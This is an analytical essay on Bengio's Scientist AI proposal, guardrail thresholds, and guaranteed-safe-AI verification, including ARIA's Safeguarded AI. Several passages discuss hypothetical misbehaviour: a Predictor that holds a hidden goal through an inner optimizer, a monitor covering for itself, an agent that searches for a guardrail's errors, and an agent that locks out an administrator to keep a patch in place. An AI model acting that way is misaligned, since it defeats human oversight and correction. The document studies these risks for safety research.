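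Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range. The calculation starts from the chance of success if the system gave no answer, say 40%. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, and repeating the step lowers it towards 10%. Under mild conditions, the system then reports a range of 10% to 40%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer reports 10% to 90%, which is less useful to the founder. The designers still have to choose between the two versions, but only once, before anyone asks a question.

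A simpler idea is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder will read it, so the answer would describe a situation that won't occur. Fornasiere and colleagues prefer to ask what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, but they say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. This is hard partly because the founder hears only one forecast, so there is no record of what would have happened after a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

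### The argument from coordinated errors

Training starts from a network with random weights, which is too incoherent to pursue anything. It moves the network towards the Bayesian posterior, which Bengio and colleagues argue has no goals either. The Predictor could still acquire a goal during training, and the safety argument addresses this possibility with three premises.

**Serious harm takes many errors that fit together.** A guardrail uses the Predictor's own harm estimates to block answers that look too dangerous, so a harmful plan would get through only if the Predictor understated the danger again and again. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies for each of them. The premise doesn't hold when a single answer, such as a working recipe for a poison, can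 cause serious harm, so the argument doesn't cover those cases.

**Predictors that make such errors are rare at every level of loss.** The loss is the value of the training objective, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. The premise has to hold among Predictors about as good as the trained one. It isn't enough that dangerous Predictors are surely rare among random networks, because nearly all random networks are useless. Bengio explains the intuition with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

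Training does not favour dangerous Predictors, because it selects for agreement with the posterior and, given consequence invariance, does not reward a Predictor for bringing about harm. They could still become more common by accident, if they tend to have some property that training favours for other reasons.

Together, the premises lead to a limit that applies at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

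A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail, rather than releasing nothing, multiplies the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. The designers choose both the harm and the factor.

R_shell describes networks before training. If we group all the networks that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands by loss, R_shell is the highest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band.

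### Fifty errors or one

Suppose a certain harm requires the Predictor to understate the danger on 50 questions, and one Predictor in ten makes any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 50 is 0.1⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁵⁰. Training could make these Predictors a million times more common, and their share would still be only 10⁻⁴⁴. (For the mental-health chatbot, Bengio and colleagues multiply 10,000 errors with a chance of 1% each and get 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as a rough illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.)

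Now suppose one feature of the network causes all 50 errors, and a tenth of Predictors have it. R_shell is then about 0.1. Even if training doesn't make these Predictors any more likely, the upper bound on the chance of getting one is 10%. With a millionfold enrichment, the bound is 100,000, which rules out nothing, since no probability exceeds 1.

Shared causes of error matter even when rare. If one Predictor in a million has one, the dangerous share is about one in a million, and the 10⁻⁵⁰ from independent errors becomes irrelevant. A millionfold enrichment would then raise the bound to 1. The safety of the design therefore depends mostly on how common shared causes are, which can't be estimated by multiplying the chances of separate errors.

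It is easy to think of a shared cause, since all 50 answers come from the same weights. The guardrail compares the Predictor's estimates of the chance of harm if an answer is released and if it is withheld. Even without a hidden goal, a Predictor that never learned that its answers affect anything would give the same estimate both times, and the guardrail would let every answer through.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by requiring training to give questions about harm a minimum weight. A Predictor that gets all of them wrong should then have a higher loss, which puts it in a different band from good Predictors. But R_shell uses the worst band, so one bad band at a high loss would spoil the bound even if training rarely ended there. An appendix gives a finer version that weights each band by the chance that training is in it.

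The appendix also explains why dangerous Predictors should be rare. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per possible question. If a harm depends on 50 dimensions out of a million, and the errors point in a random direction, on average only 0.005% of the squared error falls on those 50. A Predictor is dangerous only if that share is far larger, which is extremely unlikely for a random direction in so many dimensions.

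The argument is weakest where it assumes that the network's errors point in a random direction. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible questions, so its answers can't all vary independently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which the network's answers can change a lot while its loss barely changes.

### What the theorem proves

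| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is small | Informal argument from geometry |
| C_bad is small | Informal argument from consequence invariance |
| The Predictor gets close to the posterior | Assumption |
| The posterior, behind its guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment | Assumption |

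The proof of the bound is short. If no band starts with a dangerous share above R_shell, and training multiplies no band's share by more than C_bad, then the overall dangerous share can't exceed R_shell times C_bad. A similar inequality could hold for a model trained on human approval, but C_bad might be enormous. The case for safety therefore depends on both numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

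The assumption about a whole deployment is also substantial. The guardrail judges one answer at a time, so small risks from many answers could add up to a large one. A developer would have to show separately that the total stays low, for instance by setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among the answers.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier harm bound by Bengio and others for assuming that one of the theories the system considers is true. Checking this assumption would require showing that the system understands the world well enough to recognise harm, which is much of what the bound was meant to provide.

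Bengio and colleagues make a similar assumption in their newer argument about accuracy. They defend it by arguing that the system can express any theory that a computer program can. The newer safety bound doesn't need the assumption, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimates. But if the posterior misses a hazard, a Predictor that exposes people to it can count as safe.

### Inner optimizers and self-knowledge

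An inner optimizer is a process inside a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal the training objective never specified. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in 2019. Inner optimizers are a natural worry about Scientist AI because predicting people who make plans probably requires something like planning inside the network.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. An inner optimizer would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and they argue that such patterns are rare among Predictors with the same loss.

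This reply is weakest against inner optimizers, where the argument most needs it, because a single inner optimizer can cause all 50 errors. Random networks almost never contain one, but R_shell also concerns random networks that happen to predict very well without any training. Nobody knows what share of those networks would contain a planner with aims of its own. Consequence invariance doesn't help, because it restricts training and these networks have had none.

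A better argument comes from comparing training methods. A system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly become an agent, because training would keep whatever moved the price. A system scored one answer at a time on fixed data is under much less pressure to become one. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than current training produces, though we can't use it to estimate how many fewer. Some critics add that if goal-free training needs far more computation to reach the same ability, the extra computation might itself produce an agent, and no experiment has settled this.

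Other critics deny that a predictor can be kept separate from an agent. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when somebody always plays its top-rated move. Defenders answer that an agent is dangerous because it selects its outputs to reach an outcome and will change them if people try to stop it, whereas an honest predictor's answer depends on what is true, whatever people plan to do with it. That difference is real, although self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception. But it does not protect people when somebody always acts on the predictor's top-rated option.

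Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would also have no situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Critics doubted this, because an accurate model of the world must include the computers it runs on and the people who read its answers. The 2026 version lets the Predictor reason about its own released answers. Situational awareness doesn't give the Predictor a preference between outcomes, but it would make an inner optimizer that had a preference more effective at pursuing it.

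Bengio and colleagues add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder. This is a modest obstacle, because fifty calls to the same weights can follow the same policy without communicating, and the Scaffold may include earlier questions in the context anyway.

### A biased prior or dataset

Consequence invariance is defined relative to the prior, so it doesn't rule out a biased prior. If the prior strongly favoured the hypothesis that one company's medicines are safe, the exact posterior would inherit the bias and still satisfy the definition. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a neutral prior and neutral data collection, and exclude deliberate tampering from their analysis. They think it would be difficult to select data that steers the system towards a particular outcome, and very unlikely that such data would be selected by accident.

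Ordinary bias is much more likely. If scientists publish successful drug trials but not failed ones, the posterior may be too optimistic about drugs, though nobody intended it. Contextualization gives some protection against planted falsehoods, but it doesn't rule out an attack on the software that labels the records.

The posterior might also attribute some of its data to a malicious agent, such as a group that plants false records. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would make the system more cautious, because a Predictor that infers such a group exists would also predict harm from it.

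Successive versions create a slower feedback loop. The first Predictor's answers change what people do and write, and the developer trains the second Predictor on the results. This alone doesn't reward any answer. But if the developer keeps the settings that produced popular Predictors and drops the rest, then over several versions it would be selecting Predictors by hand for their consequences. The rule clearly covers the updates and checkpoints within one training run, but it is much less clear that it covers a company's decisions about what to build next.

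### What the argument leaves out

The theorem addresses the danger that a single Predictor acquires goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues say it does not cover people misusing honest answers, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, interactions among several Predictors, or agents built on top of a Predictor.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, lists most of these exclusions and describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is too strong. LawZero's own example of a question the guardrail should block is whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and a more accurate answer to that would be more useful to a poisoner. The theorem also doesn't compare the design's accuracy with that of current models, so it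 can't show that the design has no alignment tax.

### How to test it

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments but propose several. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. If they found many in a group, R_shell could not be small. They could also check whether anything the training algorithm uses, such as the gradients that guide its updates, helps identify the dangerous Predictors within a group. If it does, C_bad may be large. Bengio and colleagues also propose fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.

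A search that found no dangerous Predictors would be only weak evidence that they are safe. If a team trained 1,000 Predictors and none was dangerous, it could be 95% confident only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%, a limit far higher than 10⁻⁴⁴. The Predictors would also have to be small, since nobody can afford 1,000 training runs at the frontier, and small ones may be incapable of the planning the researchers are looking for.

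Measuring the correlation between errors first would be more practical. At modest cost, a team could train a few hundred small Predictors, ask each one 50 questions about harm with known answers, and see whether those that understate one danger tend to understate the others. A strong correlation would undermine the argument from rarity. If the correlation were weak, that would be the first experimental evidence for the argument, though larger networks could still behave differently.

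## From predictor to guardrail and agent

A Predictor that only answers questions can't install software or book a flight, the sort of work customers want from AI agents. Bengio plans to build an agent that can in two stages. First, the Predictor would serve as a guardrail that checks what existing agents propose to do. This is LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Later, an agent would choose its actions using the Predictor's answers about which of them would work.

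### How the guardrail decides

Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the software runs a hospital pharmacy, and the harm to prevent is a daytime failure of the pharmacy's system. The Scaffold then takes four steps:

1. It holds the patch back and gathers the context, such as the task and the agent's earlier actions.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely a failure is if the patch goes in.
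3. It asks how likely a failure is if nothing is done.
4. It compares the two answers and blocks the patch if the increase reaches a threshold, α.

The comparison uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If p₁ is the probability of harm with the action and p₀ the probability without it, then

excess = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

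A negative result counts as zero.

Both questions are about what the patch would cause. Hospitals often install urgent patches when something is already going wrong, so patches and failures can appear together in the records even if the patches are harmless. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the Predictor be trained on questions about the effects of interventions, meaning deliberate changes.

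The baseline keeps the guardrail from attributing to the patch failures that would happen anyway, but it assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. Suppose attackers already know about the flaw and have a 25% chance of reaching patient records if it is left open. The patch cuts that chance to 5% but raises the chance of a daytime failure from 0.1% to 0.2%. A guardrail that checks only for failures might block the patch and leave the records exposed. Bengio and colleagues say that thresholds need separate analysis where abstaining is risky, and that an agent needs a conservative default to fall back on. Lu and Bengio would also let the surrounding software request a revised plan, add controls or refer the decision to a person.

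### Choosing the threshold

The log-odds rule gives the same score to some very different risks.

| Harm without the action | Harm with it | Extra cases per 1,000 actions | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 40% | 150 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 35% | 100 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 4.61 |

The actions in the first two rows both double the odds of harm, so both score about 0.69, the logarithm of 2. No single threshold can separate them, although the second causes 150 times as many extra failures. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would block the first action, which causes one extra failure per 1,000, and allow the third, which causes 100 per 1,000.

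This sensitivity to small probabilities is useful when the harm would be catastrophic. The action in the last row makes a very rare event 100 times as likely. If that event were an epidemic, most people would want to block the action, but a rule that ignored increases below one percentage point would allow it. A sensible guardrail would probably limit both the excess log-odds and the added probability, with different limits for different harms. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described a simpler threshold on the probability of harm, which would also vary with the kind of harm.

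Estimates of rare harms must also be very accurate. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy limits its error in percentage points. An error of two points hardly matters at 25%, but it makes 0.1% and 0.2% indistinguishable. To apply the rule in the first row, a developer would need errors well below a tenth of a point. The designers must also choose a floor, because Bengio and colleagues cut off probabilities close to 0 and 1 to avoid infinite log-odds. With a floor of 0.01%, both probabilities in the last row would count as 0.01% and the excess would be zero.

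The deployment as a whole also needs a limit. If 50 actions each add 0.1 to the log-odds of the same failure, together they multiply its odds by about 148 and raise its probability from, for example, 0.1% to 13%.

Bengio told Wiblin that society should decide how much risk to accept, but the formal paper leaves the choice of harm and threshold to the system's designer. This matters because a developer loses customers if its guardrail blocks too much, while the patients suffer if it blocks too little. It would make more sense for a public body to set the limits on harm to third parties and let the hospital choose stricter ones. Few people have an opinion on whether α should be 0.4 or 0.7, so the public body would have to ask about something more familiar, such as how many extra pharmacy failures a year are acceptable, and have engineers derive α from the answer.

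People also have to say what counts as harm. Bengio would have the designers describe it in ordinary language, because he thinks nobody can write a mathematical definition for matters involving people and society. The Predictor would then allow for several readings of the description. Suppose "harm to patients" might or might not include a delayed prescription. If the risk is 0.1% on the narrow reading and 40% on the broad one, and the Predictor gives the broad reading a 20% chance of being the intended one, the overall estimate is about 8%, so the ambiguity makes the guardrail more cautious than it would be on the narrow reading alone.

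The closest experimental evidence comes from guardrails that use other models' predictions of the consequences of an agent's actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving such predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Letting the predictions constrain the agent could protect against harm, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the agents sometimes completed fewer tasks. The guardrails also made the agents much more expensive to run. The result shows that asking a model about consequences does not guarantee a safer agent, but it doesn't refute Bengio's design, because these predictors did not have Scientist AI's training.

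### From judging actions to choosing them

The same Predictor can help to choose an action. Bengio's starting point in the 80,000 Hours interview is to ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The Scaffold could put this question for each candidate and pick the highest answer:

best action = the a with the highest Q(user's goal and safety goal | context, do a)

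Here "do a" means the system carries out action a. Suppose the Predictor gives these (invented) estimates for the pharmacy patch, and that the chance of a daytime failure is 0.1% if nobody installs it.

| Action | Flaw repaired | No daytime failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | 99% | 91% | 90.1% |
| Back up and install tonight | 89% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| Do nothing | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |

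Under the combined question, installing the patch now ranks highest despite a 9% risk of failure, because the higher chance of a repair outweighs that risk. The agent therefore still needs the guardrail. Installing now has an excess of about 4.6, so the guardrail would block it at any reasonable threshold, leaving the night-time installation as the best choice.

Bengio thinks the system could choose scientific experiments in a similar way. The user's goal would be to learn as much as possible, and a probabilistic predictor can estimate in advance how much an experiment would reveal. The safety goal would be to avoid hurting anyone. For practical skills, such as finding the right button on a web page, he would train the Predictor on records of what other agents did and what followed. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own attempts, but the Predictor could learn from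 anyone's. Training would reward it for explaining the records rather than for succeeding at the task.

### One network for both jobs

The guardrail and the part that chooses actions, known as the policy, could be separate networks. Bengio objects that a capable policy trained by reinforcement learning might learn where the guardrail makes mistakes, especially if it has data on past rejections. He thinks the guardrail could not prevent this, because every neural network makes some errors.

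He would instead train one network to answer both kinds of question. The developer would then control both the policy and the harm estimates, and could stop the policy from optimising heavily where those estimates are unreliable. This requires the network to estimate the reliability of its own answers. For one action, it might estimate a 0.2% risk of failure, with high confidence that the risk lies between 0.1% and 0.3%. For another, involving an unfamiliar system, it might give the same estimate with a range of 0.01% to 20%. The Scaffold could approve the first action and reject the second. Uncertainty about an estimate differs from a probability near 50%, since the network can estimate a fair coin's chance of landing heads at 50% with high confidence.

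The disadvantage of sharing a network is that the policy and the guardrail can make the same mistake. If the network wrongly predicts that a drug is harmless, the policy may recommend the drug and the guardrail will approve it. A separately built guardrail might catch the mistake. Wiblin noted that Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself, and said that a judge built differently would be more likely to flag problems. Bengio agreed, because a monitor with hidden goals might cover for itself. His own agent would avoid that danger only if its network is honest, and even an honest network could make the same mistake in both roles. The independent checks in Lu and Bengio's wider design would help catch such mistakes.

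### Does choosing actions bring the pressure back?

Like the program that rates chess moves, the Predictor becomes part of an agent once somebody always acts on its top-rated option. Bengio now presents this as an advantage. But an agent that picks the action with the best predicted effects is selecting for effects on the world, which Scientist AI's training avoids doing.

This can cause harm even if the Predictor has no goals. If 1% of possible actions are dangerous and the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 of those, then one action in 100,000 is both dangerous and approved. When the Scaffold compares ten candidates, the chance that they include at least one such action is 0.01%. When it compares 100,000, the chance is 63%. Dangerous actions may also look the most effective because they skip precautions. The Scaffold would then choose one whenever the guardrail had approved it, even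 though nobody designed the search to look for the guardrail's mistakes.

The search therefore brings back some optimisation pressure. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't change the Predictor's weights, so the network doesn't get better at finding loopholes over time. Engineers can also see the search in the Scaffold's code and limit it, for example by comparing fewer candidates or accepting the first one that is good enough. These limits reduce capability, since a hard task may need a long search.

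Another problem comes from the goal itself. Suppose the user wants the patch to stay in place for a month, and an administrator may remove it. Locking her out of the system would make success more likely, and an honest Predictor would report that. The agent could therefore interfere with human control because doing so serves its goal, even if nothing is hidden in the weights, so the safety goal has to rule interference out. Bengio and colleagues list escape from human oversight among the harms a guardrail should cover. They also acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They answer that the definition needn't be perfect, because in their paper it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is less reassuring for an agent, because it would search for actions that satisfy whatever definition it has.

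Training could bring back more of the pressure. Comparing thousands of actions one by one is slow, so developers would probably want the network to learn to propose good ones directly. Rewarding it for proposing actions with high predicted success would conflict with the rule for the Predictor, which forbids selection for predicted consequences as well as real ones. Because the two parts share weights, such a reward might also lower the harm estimates for actions the policy favours. Bengio says the right joint training avoids this. One possibility is to give the policy a fixed target too, such as the probability that somebody took a certain action given that both goals were achieved. It's hard to judge whether that would work without a detailed design.

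### Where the proof stops

The safety bound in Bengio and colleagues' formal paper doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor. They do allow the Scaffold to use tools such as web searches and databases, provided the results only inform the current answer. If a learned component selects the searches, it must be judged by the accuracy of the answers, not by any effect on the world.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio goes further and says that the same kind of mathematics can show that an agentic Scientist AI would be safe, with an exponentially small chance of reaching a difficult harmful goal of its own accord. He mentions 99.999% as the scale of safety he has in mind, but only for deceptive behaviour. The formal paper came out after the interview and doesn't include that result. LawZero describes agentic extensions as a current research direction, and Bengio expects the agent to take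 years rather than months.

The proof doesn't fully cover the near-term product either. A guardrail attached to another company's agent has to evaluate whatever that agent proposes, and the agent may have learned to propose things the guardrail misjudges. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their analysis. Their argument that harmful errors rarely coincide applies to errors that arise by accident in training, and it offers much less reassurance when a capable agent searches for those errors.

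### If the checker is good enough, why keep the agent?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that read prompts before a more powerful, untrusted model receives them. They proved that, for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can block harmful prompts while letting nearly all innocent ones through. Roughly speaking, the filter can't detect a harmful prompt if doing so takes more computing than it has. The proof assumes, as some cryptography does, that certain problems can't be solved without a minimum amount of computing.

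The theorem shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that handle cryptocurrency) that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

A second theorem shows that, for some definitions of harm, a filter that reads the model's output can't tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it has more computing power than the model. A guardrail that abstains when uncertain can block these harmful outputs only by blocking safe ones too, because it must give the same estimate to any two actions that look identical to it. Ball and colleagues add that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm may be to carry it out. But the proof uses a definition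 of harm constructed to produce this result, and it's unclear how often real harms are so well concealed.

They then apply their results to Scientist AI and pose a dilemma. A guardrail weaker than the agent can't reliably block everything harmful. The 2025 version of the proposal accepted that the guardrail must match the agent's intelligence. But if developers have a trustworthy guardrail that is as capable as the agent and about as expensive to run, why would they use the untrusted agent?

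One answer is that checking can be easier than doing. It takes skill to write a program to schedule a hospital's nurses, but anyone can check that the schedule never gives a nurse two shifts at once. Bengio told Wiblin that a guardrail needs less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. But he warned in the same interview that an agent might defeat a less intelligent monitor. The two statements are compatible only if the guardrail is as good as the agent at judging harm, even though it is worse at other things.

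A model can be good at some tasks and bad at others. Wiblin recalled that models from a year or two earlier had a great deal of knowledge but were bad at navigating a web page. Similarly, a Predictor could assess the dangers of a patch as well as the agent does and still be much worse at installing it. This seems to be the best reason to keep both the Predictor and the agent, at least until somebody builds a capable agent from the Predictor.

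Some checks need hardly any intelligence. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested guardrails made of ordinary coded rules. In 20% to 78% of task runs, depending on the test, agents without these guardrails broke requirements that the rules could enforce. The guardrails made these violations impossible and left the agents at least as useful. A hospital, for example, can stop an agent from deleting prescriptions by withholding permission to do so, however clever the agent is. But no one can write such a rule for every harm, and a Predictor is most valuable for the harms that are hard to define in code.

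Bengio's long-term plan largely accepts the dilemma. Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence and judgement can't be separated, and Bengio's agent would have both in one network, with no untrusted model to supervise. He sees the guardrail as a way to reduce the risks from today's agents and gain time to build that agent. The dilemma wouldn't apply to it, but the case for safety would depend on the agent itself, and there is no published proof that it would be safe.

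## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a modelled world

Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a 17-author proposal to make proof a condition for letting an AI system act. The paper begins with the weakness of testing, which can find failures but can't show that none are left. It compares today's AI with the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers had worked out the theory.

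Guaranteed safe AI, as they call their approach, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model

Other people can check the certificate themselves. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its outputs take effect only after the verifier accepts them.

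### An insulin pump, from model to certificate

Suppose an AI model sets the doses for an insulin pump. (The numbers are invented, and a real model would be much more complicated.) Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood glucose until they lose consciousness, so the specification is that glucose never falls below 4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The world model makes four assumptions:

1. A unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 1 and 3 mmol/L in total.
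2. A dose stops acting within six hours.
3. Nothing except insulin lowers glucose.
4. The sensor's reading is within 1 mmol/L of the true value.

The model leaves many things open, including what the patient will eat and exactly how strongly the insulin will work. Researchers in formal methods, the field that studies proofs about computer systems, call this nondeterminism. The verifier has to cover every case the model allows, including the worst one.

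When the AI proposes a dose of d units, the verifier approves it only if

y − 1 − 3(A + d) ≥ 4

where y is the sensor reading and A is the insulin delivered in the past six hours. The left side is the lowest level glucose could reach. If the reading is 14 and the patient has had one unit, the verifier approves up to 2 units. If the AI proposes 2.5, the pump delivers nothing.

To prove that this rule always works, let G be the true glucose level and I the insulin that has yet to act, and define a margin M = G − 3I. When u units of insulin act, G falls by at most 3u and I falls by u, so M doesn't fall. Food raises G and therefore M. Only a new dose lowers M, and the verifier approves one only if M stays at 4 or above. So if M starts at 4 or above, it stays there. G is never smaller than M, so glucose never falls below 4.

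The margin is an example of a barrier function, one of several kinds of certificate. A sceptic can check the argument in a few minutes without knowing anything about the AI. A computer can check longer proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. People then have to understand the checker, but not the proof or the AI system.

### What the certificate proves

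The certificate proves that if the four assumptions hold and the pump follows the rule, the AI can't push the patient's glucose below 4, whatever doses it proposes. This holds even if the AI is trying to hurt the patient, which no amount of testing could guarantee.

The proof doesn't show that its assumptions are true. The third is false, because exercise also lowers glucose, so a patient could faint on a run even though the proof is valid.

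The designers could widen the model to allow for exercise. A more cautious model makes the guarantee easier to believe, but it also makes the pump less useful. If exercise might lower blood glucose by another 3 mmol/L in the next six hours, the largest dose the verifier can approve in the example drops from 2 units to 1. If exercise might lower it by another 6, the verifier can't approve any insulin.

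The specification also has a gap, because a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies it but would eventually kill a patient with type 1 diabetes. The designers would need to add an upper limit on glucose. To prove that the pump keeps glucose below that limit, they would need limits on what the patient eats. They would also need a better fallback than delivering nothing, which is safe for an hour but not for a week. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guaranteed safe system needs a trustworthy backup suited to its use, and give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't simply switch off in traffic.

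Doubt about the model can enter the calculation. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the pump acts every five minutes and ε is 0.001%. The guarantee is then 99.7% for a day but only 35% for a year. No proof can supply ε, so it has to come from measurements or judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs and hand control to the backup if observations stop fitting the model, which helps when the mismatch is detected before harm occurs.

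### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
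| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests based on a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physics correctly | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
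| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Search that shows how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

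"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The insulin pump would have a verifier at level 9 or 10, but its world model and specification would be at about level 3. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a sensor rigorously and its users loosely. But a level 10 proof about a level 1 world model would only guarantee how the system behaves in a simulator that nobody understands.

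Learned world models are attractive because experts can't write a model of everything by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to treat the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. He writes that existing ways of verifying a system while it learns need an accurate model of the dangers, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large domains.

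### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first director, divided it into three parts. One would build software for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates, another would train specialised AI to use that software, and the last would apply both to real problems. He hoped to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could be profitable in safety-critical industries, and so help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper, a verifier that every output must pass.

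In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the training part shortly before applications closed for its second phase. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

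Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million for training went to the software tools instead. She adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The first plan was meant to restrict how companies deploy frontier AI, whereas the new one mostly protects other systems from attack and can succeed even if no AI company changes how it trains or deploys its models.

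Cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple's example is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet data they used to send over dedicated wires. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Six other teams work on social questions, such as how to fit specifications to a society's values.

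Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She would instead train a second network to act as the certificate, as the margin M does for the insulin pump. Finding such a certificate takes a lot of computing, but checking it takes much less. Her thesis reports no finished demonstration of this or any other application. Its best evidence comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

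### Cheaper proofs for software

The verified components in HACMS included seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few companies could afford that for ordinary software.

AI has since made proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, largely on its own. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. These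 proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs small test programs on many generated inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 of these programs and every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never try them all. The proofs show that, for every such input, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

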